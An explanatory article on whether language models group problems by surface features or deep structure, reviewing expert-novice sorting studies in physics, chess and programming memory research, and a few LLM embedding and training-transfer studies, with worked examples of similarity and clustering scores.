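# Do language models group problems by surface features or by deep structure, as human experts do?

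## What do "surface feature" and "deep structure" mean, and how can a model group problems?

Two problems can be similar because they mention the same things or because the same idea solves both. Psychologists have long used this difference to tell beginners from experts. Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (*Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, 1981) found that undergraduates sorted physics problems mostly by the objects in them, while doctoral students sorted them mostly by the laws that solve them. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now solve such problems too, so we can ask which kind of similarity they use to group them.

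Four short mechanics problems illustrate the difference. They cover every combination of two objects, a spring and a ramp, and two principles, conservation of energy (the total energy at the start equals the total at the end) and Newton's second law (force equals mass times acceleration).

| | Conservation of energy | Newton's second law |
|---|---|---|
| **Spring** | A 2 kg block slides over a frictionless floor at 3 m/s and hits a spring of stiffness 200 N/m. How far does the spring compress? | A 2 kg block on a frictionless floor holds a spring of stiffness 200 N/m compressed by 0.3 m. What is the block's acceleration at the moment of release? |
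| **Ramp** | A 2 kg block starts from rest at the top of a frictionless 30° ramp, 5 m high. How fast is it moving at the bottom? | A 2 kg block starts from rest at the top of a frictionless 30° ramp, 5 m high. What is its acceleration? |

Pairing these problems by row gives "spring problems" and "ramp problems". Pairing them by column takes some physics. In the energy column, the block's energy of motion becomes energy in the spring (½mv² = ½kx², so x = 0.3 m), and on the ramp, energy of height becomes energy of motion (mgh = ½mv², so v is about 9.9 m/s). In the other column, one finds the force and divides by the mass to get the acceleration, which is 30 m/s² for the spring and 4.9 m/s² for the ramp. The problems within a column share a procedure, even though their equations don't look much alike.

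### Surface, depth and what lies between

A surface feature is anything a reader can take from the wording of a problem: its objects, keywords, format or variable names. In physics, Chi and colleagues treated the objects, the physics terms in the text (such as "friction") and the physical arrangement (such as a block on an inclined plane) as surface features. Grouping by surface features involves more than matching words, since the novices in their study treated a merry-go-round and a rotating disk as the same sort of thing.

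A problem's deep structure is the principle, relation or method that determines how to solve it. Its cover story is the setting, which a writer can change without changing the solution. Cover stories can mislead. Chi and colleagues included two problems worded in terms of energy whose main principle was conservation of momentum. Two problems are near-misses if they have almost the same wording but different deep structures, like the two ramp problems above. Chi and colleagues used a similar pair, in which a man lowers himself on a rope that runs over a pulley to a block. The solver has to find the tension in the rope in one version and the man's speed when he lands in the other.

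A schema is stored knowledge about a type of problem, including how to recognize it and how to solve it. Psychologists distinguish it from a chunk, which is a group of items that a person stores and recalls as one unit, such as a familiar arrangement of chess pieces. A problem's surface wording can bring a schema to mind. In an example from Chi and colleagues, someone who hears "a river steamer" at the start of an algebra problem may already guess that it will compare speeds upstream and downstream. Wording is often a good clue to structure, which is partly why it is hard to tell which one a solver is using.

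A problem can also have more than one deep structure. The speed at the bottom of the ramp also follows from Newton's second law, since an acceleration of 4.9 m/s² along a 10 m slope gives the same 9.9 m/s. In Chi and colleagues' study, the assistant who prepared the problems solved some of them both ways and listed each under the principle that gave the simplest or most elegant solution, so an answer key for deep structure depends partly on judgment.

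What counts as "deep" also depends on the purpose. A topic such as algebra is deeper than wording ("a problem about trains") but shallower than method ("isolate the unknown"). A librarian shelving textbooks wants the topic, while a student who is stuck wants the method. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues, 2026) separates topic from method with a table like the one above. Its topics are probability and combinatorics (the mathematics of counting arrangements). Its methods are invariant reasoning, which looks for a quantity that stays fixed while other things change, and double counting, which counts one collection in two ways and compares the results.

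Other researchers define deep structure differently. *Beyond Surface Structure* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for the core meaning of a question, including its numbers, so blanking out the 50 in "What is 50 times 20?" changes the deep structure. By contrast, *Seeing Deep Structure From the Interactions of Surface Features* (Chi and VanLehn, 2012) treats two problems about one car overtaking another as describing the same situation even when the speeds differ. A model could do well by one definition and badly by the other, so a claim that models "grasp deep structure" means little unless the reader knows which definition it uses.

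### What there is to look at inside a model

Before a language model processes a problem, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, often thousands of them. The lists then pass through a series of processing stages called layers, each of which revises a token's list using the lists of the tokens before it. A token's list at a given layer is called a hidden state. Because each layer adds information from the context, the word "block" has a different hidden state after a sentence about a spring than after a sentence about a ramp.

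An embedding is a single list of numbers that represents a whole text. Researchers can make one by averaging a model's hidden states or by taking the hidden state at the last token, though developers often train a separate model to produce embeddings. Many models also write a reasoning trace, which is the text they produce while working towards an answer. The tokens in the trace have hidden states too, so researchers can examine a model's hidden states after it has read a problem or while it is solving it.

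To compare two such lists, researchers usually treat them as arrows and measure the angle between them. Cosine similarity multiplies the lists entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the lengths of the two arrows:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96. Some models give high scores to almost any two texts, so a pair's score is useful mainly in comparison with the scores of other pairs.

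Clustering divides many lists into groups that are not defined in advance. In the common k-means method, the researcher chooses the number of groups and the program places that many centres among the lists. It assigns each list to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats these two steps until little changes. The method returns groups even when the lists have no natural ones.

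A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a model's hidden states to predict a property of a problem, such as whether energy conservation solves it. If the probe succeeds on problems outside its training set, this shows only that the hidden states contain information that predicts the property. The model may not use that information, and the probe's predictions may depend on a word that tends to appear in energy conservation problems.

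Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder without first choosing a property to look for. This second network represents a hidden state as a few active features from a large set, then approximately reconstructs the hidden state from them. Researchers look at the texts that activate a feature and try to work out what it stands for. One feature might respond to springs and another to before-and-after comparisons. A latent concept is a group or direction in the hidden states that appears to stand for something in this way, based on a label that people supply.

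### Three senses of "grouping"

In the plainest sense, a model groups problems when it is asked to sort them and name the groups. This resembles a card sort, an experiment in which people put problems into groups of their own making. In *The Boiling-Frog Problem of Physics Education*, Kortemeyer (2025) asked GPT-5 Thinking, an OpenAI model, to sort 60 exam questions by similarity of solution. The model grouped them by topic, which is less superficial than a group like "car problems" but narrower than a group of all problems that involve energy conservation. However, a model trained on physics textbooks may have learned to write a list of categories that reads like an expert's, which is a different skill from using the categories.

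Grouping can also mean closeness inside the model. Researchers can check which problems have similar hidden states, fall into the same cluster or activate the same features, without prompting the model to compare them. But the result depends on which layer, token and measure they pick.

In the remaining sense, a model groups two problems if it treats them alike when solving them. It may apply the same method to both, make the same mistake on both, or get better at one after training on the other. This sense is closest to what a teacher cares about, but testing it takes longer and doesn't show what happens inside the model.

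Training transfer and embedding similarity can disagree about how a model groups problems. Goudarzi and colleagues trained five small open models on 450 worked solutions from one cell of their table of topics and methods, then tested them on another cell. For example, a model tested on probability problems that invariant reasoning solves could be trained on combinatorics problems that use invariants (same method) or on probability problems that use double counting (same topic). Same-method training gave an accuracy 10.8 percentage points higher on average, and it gave the higher accuracy in all 20 pairings of model and target. But the embeddings of the target problems were closer to those of same-topic training problems. The highest cosine similarity between a target problem and any training problem averaged 0.739 for same-topic problems and 0.705 for same-method ones.

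The experiment shows that the similarity of two problem statements is a poor guide to whether training on one problem helps with the other. It doesn't show that the five models' own hidden states grouped the problems by topic. The gap in the embeddings is small, and they came from a separate embedding model that was given only the problem statements, while the training material also included the solutions, which show the method.

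### Scoring a grouping against a key

Saying that a grouping "looks structural" isn't much of a measurement. The usual score is the adjusted Rand index, which compares a grouping with an answer key by looking at pairs of problems:

(pairs together in both − number expected by chance) / (maximum − number expected by chance)

In the spring and ramp example, the structure key puts two pairs together, the energy pair and the Newton pair. Four problems can be split into two pairs in three ways. One split is the key itself, which shares both pairs with the key, and the other two share none. A random split therefore shares (2 + 0 + 0)/3 = 2/3 of a pair with the key on average, and the maximum is 2. Sorting by structure scores (2 − 2/3)/(2 − 2/3) = 1, while sorting by object scores (0 − 2/3)/(2 − 2/3) = −0.5. The documentation of scikit-learn's *adjusted_rand_score*, a widely used program for this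 calculation, includes this case and gives −0.5 as the index's lowest possible value.

Without the correction for chance, sorting by object would look better than it is. Two of the six possible pairs of problems (the diagonal ones in the table) are separated in both groupings, so sorting by object scores 2 out of 6 on a plain count of agreements.

The same arithmetic covers other groupings, including those with groups of different sizes. The number expected by chance is the number of pairs in one grouping times the number in the other, divided by the number of all possible pairs. The maximum is the average of the two groupings' pair counts.

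| Grouping of the four problems | Score against structure key | Score against object key |
|---|---|---|
| By principle | 1 | −0.5 |
| By object | −0.5 | 1 |
| Diagonally (each pair shares neither) | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| All four in one group | 0 | 0 |
| Energy pair together, the other two alone | 0.57 | −0.29 |

The diagonal row is a warning about how to read such scores. A poor match with the object key doesn't make a grouping structural.

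This matters for a second paper from the same team. *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic* (Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues, 2026) clustered the solutions that eight models wrote to 3,800 mathematics problems. Clustering the solutions by their words produced groups that scored 0.38 against the topic labels. Clustering signals recorded inside the models over the same solutions produced groups that scored only 0.10. The internal groups therefore had little to do with topic. Separate evidence is needed to show that they had to do with method, because a random grouping would also score roughly 0.10.

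### Why it matters which one a solver uses

Suppose a student or a model practises only on the top-left and bottom-right problems of the first table, where springs always call for energy and ramps always call for Newton's second law. A solver who learns to use energy for springs and force for ramps gets everything right, and so does one who understands the physics, so both would get the same score on any exam drawn from the same collection. Their scores would differ on the other two problems in the table, because the first solver would pick the wrong method for both.

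Han and colleagues found this pattern in versions of Llama-3, an open language model from Meta, that they trained to spot toxic comments. In the training data, mentions of identity groups were correlated with toxicity to varying degrees. As the correlation grew stronger, the models stayed accurate on comments that fitted it, but their answers depended less on core meaning, by the researchers' measure. Han and colleagues also caution against the opposite mistake, because a model that makes errors when the wording changes may still have a grasp of the structure.

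People also have trouble recognizing deep structure. In most studies that Chi and VanLehn review, students who had solved one problem failed to apply the solution to another with the same structure but a different surface. That failure is easy to notice because the student gets stuck. Mistakes can be harder to notice, and do more damage, when two problems share a surface but differ in structure. For example, a student who has learned to solve ramp problems with forces may be asked for the speed at the bottom of the ramp and correctly calculate an acceleration of 4.9 m/s² instead.

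## What did sorting experiments show about human experts and novices?

The idea that novices notice the springs in a problem while experts notice energy conservation comes from four small studies by Chi and colleagues. They suspected that solvers recognize a problem's type early and that recognizing it brings the relevant knowledge to mind, much as chess experts seem to recognize familiar arrangements of pieces. They asked people to sort problems on cards to find out which types people use.

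The experts were eight advanced doctoral students in physics, and the novices were eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics. Each person grouped 24 textbook problems, three from each of eight chapters, by how similar their solutions were. They had no pencil or paper, so they couldn't work out the answers first. Afterwards they sorted the same problems again and explained their groups.

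Experts and novices looked similar on simple counts. The experts made 8.4 groups on average and the novices 8.6, and each person's four largest groups held most of the cards (80% for experts, 74% for novices). Experts and novices also nearly repeated their first sort on the second try. Chi and colleagues took this as a sign that the groups meant something to the sorters, but an immediate repeat is a weak test because people remember what they just did.

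Novices and experts grouped different problems together. All eight novices paired two problems about spinning disks, and seven of them paired two problems about blocks on inclined planes. Six of the eight experts paired one of those inclined-plane problems with a problem about a block that a spring pushes across a table, and they explained the pair by conservation of energy.

The group names fit this pattern, with some overlap. Six experts had a group for Newton's second law, six for energy and six for momentum. Six novices had a group for springs and four had one for inclined planes. But two experts had a group for springs, and two novices had one for momentum. Experts and novices shared five of the 20 labels that at least two people used.

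Experts were slower than novices on the first sort, taking about 45 seconds per problem compared with 30. One explanation is that experts had to work out the forces and energies involved before they could compare two problems, whereas novices could compare the objects straight away. Chi and colleagues preferred a somewhat different account, in which a solver guesses the category early and then uses knowledge of that category to understand the rest of the problem.

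### Crossing the objects with the laws

In ordinary textbook problems, objects and laws tend to go together, so a group of spring problems may also be a group of energy problems. For their second study, Chi and colleagues therefore put together 20 problems that roughly crossed objects with three kinds of law (force, energy and momentum), like a larger version of the spring and ramp table. They describe how four individuals sorted the problems but give no averages.

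The novice, who had taken one mechanics course, almost always grouped problems by the objects in them. His group "Always a block of some mass hanging down" mixed two force problems with two energy problems. He named another group "Conservation of Energy", but it held the two momentum problems with energy cover stories, so he had taken the label from the wording. A researcher who read only the group names would have counted that one as a sign of expertise.

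The same cover stories misled people with more training. A fourth-year physics major also put both problems under conservation of energy, and a physicist in the fourth study first chose energy for one of them, then changed her mind.

The physics major sorted partly by surface features and partly by physical principles. He made three separate groups of force problems, one each for pulleys, springs and inclined planes, where an expert would probably have made one. But he also separated the spring problems he thought needed forces from those he thought needed energy, which someone sorting purely by object wouldn't do. Chi and colleagues concluded that learners gradually stop relying on surface features.

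A graduate student sorted the 20 problems into three groups by law, but four didn't match the researchers' key. A professor disagreed with the key on only one, but he had an advantage because he had already spent considerable time thinking about how he would solve each problem. Chi and colleagues used the professor's sort to validate their key and attributed the graduate student's four mismatches to gaps in his knowledge.

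Mason and Singh (2011), in *Assessing Expertise in Introductory Physics Using Categorization Task*, question this step because a single professor can also make mistakes. They also asked several physics faculty whether the most elegant solution should decide where a problem belongs, as it had in the key. The faculty disagreed with each other, and many thought that any correct method was expert enough. Mason and Singh decided not to repeat the study. The study had one person at each level of training, so it illustrates a progression from objects to laws but can't show how common each pattern is.

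### What experts get from the same words

Sorting shows which problems a person groups together, but not what they know about each group. In the third study, Chi and colleagues gave two experts and two novices a list of 20 group labels and asked them to spend three minutes on each, saying everything they could about such problems and how to solve them.

When describing "inclined plane", one novice listed the angle of the plane, the mass and height of the block, and whether there was friction. He mentioned conservation of energy only at the end. One expert began with Newton's laws and conservation of energy, including the conditions under which each applies, and then described planes and blocks much as the novice had.

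Chi and colleagues rewrote these answers as if-then rules. One expert's rule was to use conservation of mechanical energy if the plane is smooth and the work done by friction if it isn't. None of the novices' rules ended in a method. Most ended in something to find, such as the mass of the block, and a few had no "then" part. The novice who mentioned conservation of energy put it in the "if" part. His rule was that if the problem involves energy conservation and the heights are known, one can solve for the energies. He knew roughly what to do once he had the principle, but he had no rule for telling when it applies. On this evidence, an expert's schema for a type of problem contains the method and the conditions for using it, while a novice's mostly describes the scene.

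The fourth study examined how people choose a method from a problem's text. The participants were two physicists who had often taught introductory mechanics and two students who had earned an A in it. They read the 20 crossed problems, thinking aloud until they settled on a "basic approach", and then named the features that had led them to it.

The physicists answered with principles and agreed on nearly every problem. Their three disagreements were over terminology, because one said "work" where the other said "conservation of energy." The students couldn't answer this way. They either described problem solving in general ("First, I figured out what was happening") or went straight to detailed equations.

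The features they cited hardly overlapped either, with only "spring" on both lists. The students named things that appear in the text, such as friction, gravity and pulleys, while the physicists named things like "before and after situation" and "no external force". Chi and colleagues call these second-order features, meaning properties of the situation that a reader has to infer from the text. For example, one problem is about a girl on a stationary merry-go-round who throws a rock. The text doesn't mention a before and an after, but she has the rock at first and later doesn't, which suggests conservation of momentum.

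This can matter a great deal, as in a problem about a block that falls onto a spring. One physicist suspected conservation of energy as soon as she read that a block falls from some height. She looked for a clear start and end and for any loss of energy, then equated the energy the block had from its height with the energy in the spring. One student thought of an equation for gravity (F = Mg) and one for springs (F = −kx), noticed that both contain F, and set them equal.

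To illustrate the student's error with made-up numbers, suppose the block has a mass of 2 kg and falls from 1 m above a spring of stiffness 200 N/m. The student's method gives a compression of Mg/k, or about 0.10 m. That is where the block would sit at rest on the spring, and it doesn't depend on the height of the fall. The physicist's method gives Mg(1 + x) = ½kx², so the spring compresses by about 0.55 m.

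In a separate test, Chi and colleagues asked eight novices and eight graduate students to circle the words that helped them judge how hard each of the 20 problems was. The two groups circled largely the same words. The graduate students circled fewer, and nearly all of theirs were among those the novices had chosen. Because participants were judging difficulty rather than choosing a method, the result is only indirect evidence, but it suggests that experts find a problem's structure by drawing more conclusions from the same words that novices notice.

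### When surface and structure compete

The results of sorting 20 cards are hard to analyse because every placement depends on the others. A simpler method is to show people a target problem and two alternatives and ask which alternative has a solution more like the target's. *Hierarchical Problem Solving as a Means of Promoting Expertise* (Mestre, Dufresne and colleagues, 1988) describes a 20-item test of this kind. In each item, only one alternative shares the target's deep structure. The four types of item differ in which alternatives resemble the target on the surface. The table shows how often three imaginary people would pick the correct alternative. The guesser's column is added here, and the other two are the researchers' predictions.

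| What the wrong and right alternatives share with the target | Goes only by surface | Goes only by structure | Guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong: surface. Right: structure | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Wrong: surface. Right: surface and structure | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Wrong: nothing. Right: structure | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Wrong: nothing. Right: surface and structure | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Average | 50% | 100% | 50% |

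Mestre and colleagues gave the test to 42 undergraduates who had earned at least a B in first-semester physics. The students averaged 60%, which is closer to the 50% expected from pure surface matching than to the score expected from pure structure matching. Someone who guesses on every item would also average 50%, so the average alone can't show that a person goes by surface. The first row helps distinguish the two, because a surface matcher does much worse there than a guesser.

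*The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices* (Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre, 1989) compared experts with novices on similarity judgments like these. The experts relied mostly on deep structure, but surface similarity clearly hurt their performance. The novices relied mostly on surface features but could use deep structure under certain conditions. The two groups therefore differed in how much they relied on each.

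In a second experiment, Hardiman and colleagues compared novices with the same amount of experience who reasoned differently. Those who relied more on principles judged similarity more as experts do and scored higher on problem solving. This doesn't show that learning to sort by principle makes people better solvers, since stronger students may simply do better at both.

Mestre and colleagues ran a more direct test by trying to change how students sort. They split 42 students into three groups of 14, and all three groups worked through the same 25 problems in five one-hour sessions. One group used a computer program that made them choose a general principle first and then work down to the details. The second used a program that looked up equations by problem type, variable or physics term, and the third used a textbook.

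The principle-first group's score on the similarity test rose from 56% to 66%, and its score on the items where surface and structure compete rose by 17 percentage points. The equation group stayed at 61%, and the textbook group fell from 62% to 58%. Dufresne, Gerace and colleagues also found that novices judged similarity more like experts after this kind of guided analysis.

On a problem-solving exam, however, all three groups improved by about 10 percentage points, and no group improved significantly more than the others. The principle-first students had used their program properly on fewer than half of the problems, so the study didn't fully test the method. But the result does show that people can get better at recognizing structure without a matching gain in problem solving, at least over a few weeks.

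### Larger classes and failed replications

Eight volunteers is a small sample of novices. Mason and Singh tested whole classes, asking 180 students in a calculus-based physics course and 223 in two algebra-based courses to sort 25 mechanics problems. Twenty-one graduate students and seven professors also did the task. Participants wrote down their groups, explained them, and could put a problem in more than one group.

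The researchers rated each group of problems as good, moderate or poor. A good group was labeled with a physics principle and contained problems that can be solved with that principle, while groups labeled with terms like "ramp" were poor. To check this scheme, the researchers had three physics teachers rate the groups made by 20 students, and the teachers agreed on more than 95% of the groups.

On the problem set given to both kinds of course, students in the calculus course placed an average of 34.4% of the problems in good groups, and students in the algebra course placed 18.7%. The professors did best, followed by the graduate students. But the graduate students' scores overlapped heavily with the calculus students' scores and were closer to them than to the professors' scores. This complicates the 1981 result, in which graduate students were the experts.

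The students also made fewer groups based on objects than the eight novices in Chi and colleagues' 1981 study. Half of those novices had a group for inclined planes, compared with 18% of the calculus students. By Mason and Singh's count, none of the novices had a group for energy principles, while 73% of the calculus students did.

The number of novices with an energy group may be one rather than zero, because Chi and colleagues listed only the labels that at least two people had used. Even so, if 73% of such students make an energy group, a sample of eight would include at most one of them only about once in 1,600 tries. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the difference, but the problems also differed. Mason and Singh could identify only seven of the original 24 problems, because the rest no longer exist. When they gave those seven, mixed in with others, to one of the algebra classes,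 31% of the students put at least one of the seven in an energy group. At that rate, a sample of eight would include at most one such student 24% of the time, so the original result would not be unusual.

Another possible reason, Mason and Singh suggest, is that their students were taking physics at the time, while the 1981 volunteers may have forgotten some of the physics they had learned. Teaching may also have changed in the decades between the studies, partly because of the original one.

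Their interviews raise a more basic doubt about what a sort measures, because someone who makes a surface-like group may still have recognized the structure. Some students chose a concrete label even though they knew which law applied. One student who had made a group called "friction" explained that "force" seemed too vague, because Newton's law solves so many problems. The professors tended to use both kinds of label, putting a problem under its main principle and often also under something more specific, such as tension.

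Professors also made mistakes. Some filed a problem under the wrong principle, and others noticed only one of the two principles needed to solve a problem. When the researchers asked some of them to look again or outline a solution, they corrected themselves.

Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the original result. Kortemeyer, who later gave a card sort to GPT-5, calls the experiment "notoriously difficult to replicate" in *The Boiling-Frog Problem of Physics Education*. The number of attempts is unknown, but Wolf, Dougherty and Kortemeyer (2012), in *An empirical approach to interpreting card-sorting data*, mention an informal survey of physics education researchers which suggested that most fail and go unpublished.

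Wolf and colleagues asked 18 physics professors and 23 students to sort 50 problems. They wanted to compare the sorts without deciding in advance what a good group looks like. The adjusted Rand index wouldn't do, because it assumes that each card is in exactly one group and their sorters could use several. They counted, for every pair of cards i and j, the number of groups that the two cards shared in a person's sort, X_ij. The distance between the sorts of two people, r and s, is then

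d(r, s) = ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ |X_ij(r) − X_ij(s)|

The factor of one half is there because the sum counts every pair twice. If nobody uses a card more than once, the distance is the number of pairs that one person put together and the other didn't.

They then ran a principal component analysis, which finds the few directions that account for most of the variation in a dataset. Two directions accounted for about 87% of it, and physics training showed up only in the second. The first mostly separated "stackers", who make a few large groups, from "spreaders", who make many small ones, and both types included professors and students. Wolf and colleagues remark that a card sort may reveal more about how someone keeps their office than about whether they are a physicist.

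Part of this result comes from the distance measure. For the four spring and ramp problems, sorting by principle and sorting by object are 4 apart, because each groups two pairs that the other separates. But a stacker who puts all four problems in one group and a spreader who keeps all four apart are 6 apart, whatever they know about physics. The number of pairs in a group grows roughly with the square of its size, so large groups strongly influence the distance. The tendency to stack or spread is real, but this measure makes it look larger than one that corrects for group size would.

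The results also depend heavily on the choice of problems. Wolf and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Veldhuis compared 94 introductory students with 20 professors. Two sets of ordinary textbook problems, one of which imitated the 1981 set, gave no clear result. The result was clear for two other sets, which varied objects and principles independently. The professors sorted these by principle, while the students did something more complicated than sorting by object.

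Wolf (2012), in *Expert and Novice Categorization of Introductory Physics Problems*, searched for the subsets of problems that best separate experts from novices. A small number of problems can separate them if the problems come from many different chapters, call for different solving processes and are easy. Wolf calls choosing problems this way "rigging" the card set. He looked for these subsets in sorts he had already collected, so they may work less well with new people.

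Requiring easy problems makes sense if sorting depends on seeing the principle at a glance, because even experts may not see it in hard problems. Wolf and colleagues cite a study by Lin and Singh in which physics faculty sorted quantum mechanics problems. The faculty's groups varied more than those for introductory mechanics, and some faculty preferred a colleague's groups to their own.

A test can separate sorting by object from sorting by principle only if it includes problems that the two methods would group differently. Researchers in other sciences have built such tests too. *Development of the Biology Card Sorting Task to Measure Conceptual Expertise* presents cards that can be grouped by type of organism or by deeper features. In *Thinking Like a Chemist*, faculty tended to sort by fundamental ideas and novices by vocabulary or by how a problem was presented. These tests show how people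 sort when surface and structure conflict, but not how often such conflicts arise in a real course.

### When it pays to go by the surface

In most courses, surface features probably don't suggest the wrong problem type very often. An algebra problem that mentions a river steamer is usually about currents, and Hinsley, Hayes and Simon found that students could often name a problem's type after hearing its first few words. The physicists in Chi and colleagues' fourth study were also quick, and one of them named a possible principle after reading, on average, only 20% of a problem.

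In *How Content Affects the Categorization and Problem Solving of Algebra Word Problems*, Blessing (1992) wrote problems with the same underlying solution but different content. Some had content typical of the problem type, such as a boat in a problem about currents, while others had content that gave no hint of the type. People categorized and solved the problems faster, and solved them more accurately, when the content was typical.

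A little arithmetic shows why using such cues is sensible. Suppose a cue points to the right principle a fraction p of the time, checking a guess takes c seconds, and working out the principle from scratch takes T seconds. Someone who guesses first and starts over after a wrong guess needs c + (1 − p)T seconds on average. This is less than T whenever

p > c / T

If a check takes 10 seconds and starting from scratch takes 45, using the cue saves time on average when it's right more than about 22% of the time. If it's right 80% of the time, the average time falls from 45 seconds to 19.

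The calculation assumes that the check catches every wrong guess, and training seems to matter most for catching them. The experts in the third study could check a guess against the conditions under which a principle applies, which the novices mostly didn't know. The professors who miscategorized problems in Mason and Singh's study knew the conditions but may not have stopped to check them, which would explain why they could correct themselves so easily. Hardiman and colleagues' experts had probably learned over the years that problems that look alike often have similar solutions, and relying on this hurt their performance on a test where it was frequently untrue.

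Surface similarity misleads professors too, and many first-year students can group problems by principle, so sorting like an expert is a matter of degree for language models as well. A model putting two ramp problems together is by itself weak evidence of how it sorts. A more informative test measures how much the model's accuracy drops when surface features and deep structure suggest different groupings, and compares that drop with those of students and professors on the same problems.

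## What does memory for computer programs reveal about experts' knowledge?

People who sort cards decide what to report, so their groups may not show everything they know. Memory experiments let researchers study how people group items without asking them for groups. Researchers give people something to memorize, such as a chess position or a page of code, then infer which items they stored together from what they recall and in what order.

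The inference relies on people's tendency to recall everything in one chunk before starting on the next. Someone who memorizes a shopping list as fruit and cleaning products will usually name all the fruit before mentioning soap. If someone recalls the same items side by side every time, they probably store those items as a unit.

### From chess positions to programs

The method comes from chess. In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot showed players a position from a real game for a few seconds and asked them to reconstruct it. Masters placed nearly all the pieces correctly, and weaker players placed far fewer. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) repeated the test with a master, a good amateur and a beginner. After seeing a board of about 25 pieces for five seconds, the master placed about 16 correctly, the amateur 8 and the beginner 4. When Chase and Simon scattered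 the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, so better general memory can't explain that advantage.

They proposed that the master stored familiar arrangements as chunks. For example, if everyone can hold four items in mind, a beginner who treats each piece as an item remembers four pieces, while a master who sees groups of four pieces remembers 16.

Gobet and Simon (1996) later reviewed a series of experiments with random chess positions in *Recall of Rapidly Presented Random Chess Positions Is a Function of Skill* and found that stronger players usually still have a small advantage in recall. One explanation is that a random board contains a few familiar patterns by chance, and stronger players know more patterns.

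In 1976, Shneiderman applied the test to programming by asking people to memorize a working program and one whose lines were in random order. Détienne's review of this research, *Expert Programming Knowledge*, reports that experts remembered programs better than novices did only when the lines were in the right order.

McKeithen, Reitman and colleagues (1981), in *Knowledge Organization and Skill Differences in Computer Programmers*, ran a similar test with 53 people: 24 beginners starting their first course in the programming language ALGOL W, 23 intermediates who had just finished that course, and six experts who taught the language. Each person studied a 31-line program for two minutes, then spent three minutes writing down what they remembered, and did this five times. Half of each group saw the program intact, and the other half saw its lines shuffled.

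Experts recalled significantly more than beginners on the intact program but not on the shuffled one. On the last trial with the intact program, experts recalled an average of about 18 lines, intermediates 13 and beginners 7. These averages were calculated by adding up the proportions of people at each level who recalled each line, as listed by McKeithen and colleagues.

The extra lines that intermediates and experts remembered came mostly from loops, which are blocks of code that repeat. Beginners remembered the opening declarations and short lines such as BEGIN. Intermediates also remembered a loop that reads numbers into a table, and experts remembered that loop and parts of a later one that swaps values. All three experts and 10 of the 12 intermediates recalled the line that opens the first loop, but none of the 12 beginners did.

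In chess, most of the difference between experts and beginners appears after just one look, but with the program it grew from trial to trial. McKeithen and colleagues suggest that a chess player can recognize a pattern at a glance, whereas a programmer needs several readings to work out what the parts of a program do. The physics experts similarly infer features that the text doesn't mention.

Only three experts saw each version, so the study could easily have missed a moderate advantage on the shuffled program. Experts were the only group that tended to recall some familiar pieces of a loop near the start of the shuffled version, which fits later findings from chess. The result may also be fragile, since Nicole de Groot's student thesis, *What's in a chunk?*, tried a version of the experiment with Java and an online questionnaire and found only marginally significant effects.

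Programmers can also guess lines they haven't stored. For example, anyone who remembers a BEGIN knows that an END must follow. McKeithen and colleagues acknowledge that experts may fill in lines this way. Guessing well also takes knowledge of how programs work, but because experts can guess, a high recall score doesn't show how much they stored.

### Working out chunks from the order of recall

A recall score doesn't show what is in a chunk. Chase and Simon had treated a long pause during recall as the boundary between two chunks. McKeithen and colleagues objected that pauses vary too much from trial to trial and show only one level of grouping, while experts may store chunks inside larger chunks. They used a technique by Reitman and Rueter that needs only the order of recall. It treats items as a chunk if a person always recalls them one after another, in any order.

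In their example, someone recalls seven items four times, in the orders ABCDEFG, DEFGCBA, DEFGBCA and BCADEFG. The table tests some candidate groups.

| Candidate | Recalls that split it up | Chunk? |
|---|---|---|
| AB | DEFGBCA and BCADEFG, where C comes between them | No |
| BC | None | Yes |
| ABC | None | Yes |
| CD | All except ABCDEFG | No |
| DE, EF, FG | None | Yes |
| DEF, EFG, DEFG | None | Yes |

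Apart from single items and the whole list, eight groups pass the test: BC, ABC, DE, EF, FG, DEF, EFG and DEFG. They form a tree with two main branches. One branch holds A and the smaller chunk BC, and this person recalls those two in either order. The other holds D, E, F and G, which the person always recalls in the same order. The tree allows only eight of the 5,040 possible orders of seven items, because the only possible changes are swapping the two branches, swapping A with BC, and swapping B with C (2 × 2 × 2).

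In the main experiment, 22 people memorized 21 of ALGOL W's reserved words, which are words such as IF and WHILE that have a fixed meaning in the language. Each person then recalled all 21 words 25 times. On 21 of those trials, the researchers gave a different starting word, so people couldn't recite one list from the top.

Chunks are very unlikely to appear by chance under these conditions. Two given words are adjacent in a random order of 21 words with probability 2/21, so the probability that they are adjacent in 25 random orders in a row is less than one in 10²⁵. The technique is more likely to miss real chunks than to produce false ones. In the seven-item example, a fifth recall in the order ADBCEFG would eliminate ABC, DE, DEF and DEFG, even though only D had moved.

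Beginners grouped the words in ways that had little to do with programming. One grouped words by first letter or length. Another seems to have made up a story, with sequences such as TRUE-IS-REAL-THEN-FALSE. Experts grouped words by what they do in a program, and intermediates mixed the two approaches. The table gives the number of people whose trees contained each chunk.

| Chunk | Experts (of 8) | Intermediates (of 6) | Beginners (of 8) |
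|---|---|---|---|
| TRUE, FALSE | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| LONG, SHORT | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| IF, THEN, ELSE | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| CASE, OF | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| FOR, STEP | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| WHILE, DO | 5 | 2 | 1 |

TRUE and FALSE belong together in English as well as in ALGOL W, so grouping them is weak evidence of expertise. CASE and OF are more informative. ALGOL W uses them together to choose one of several actions, and every expert but no beginner stored them together.

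However, experts didn't organize the words more than beginners did; the groups differed in which words they put together. McKeithen and colleagues scored each tree by how many recall orders it allowed, and found no significant difference between the groups in this score or in the depth of the trees. This makes sense, because someone who always recites the words alphabetically has a perfectly organized list that is useless for programming.

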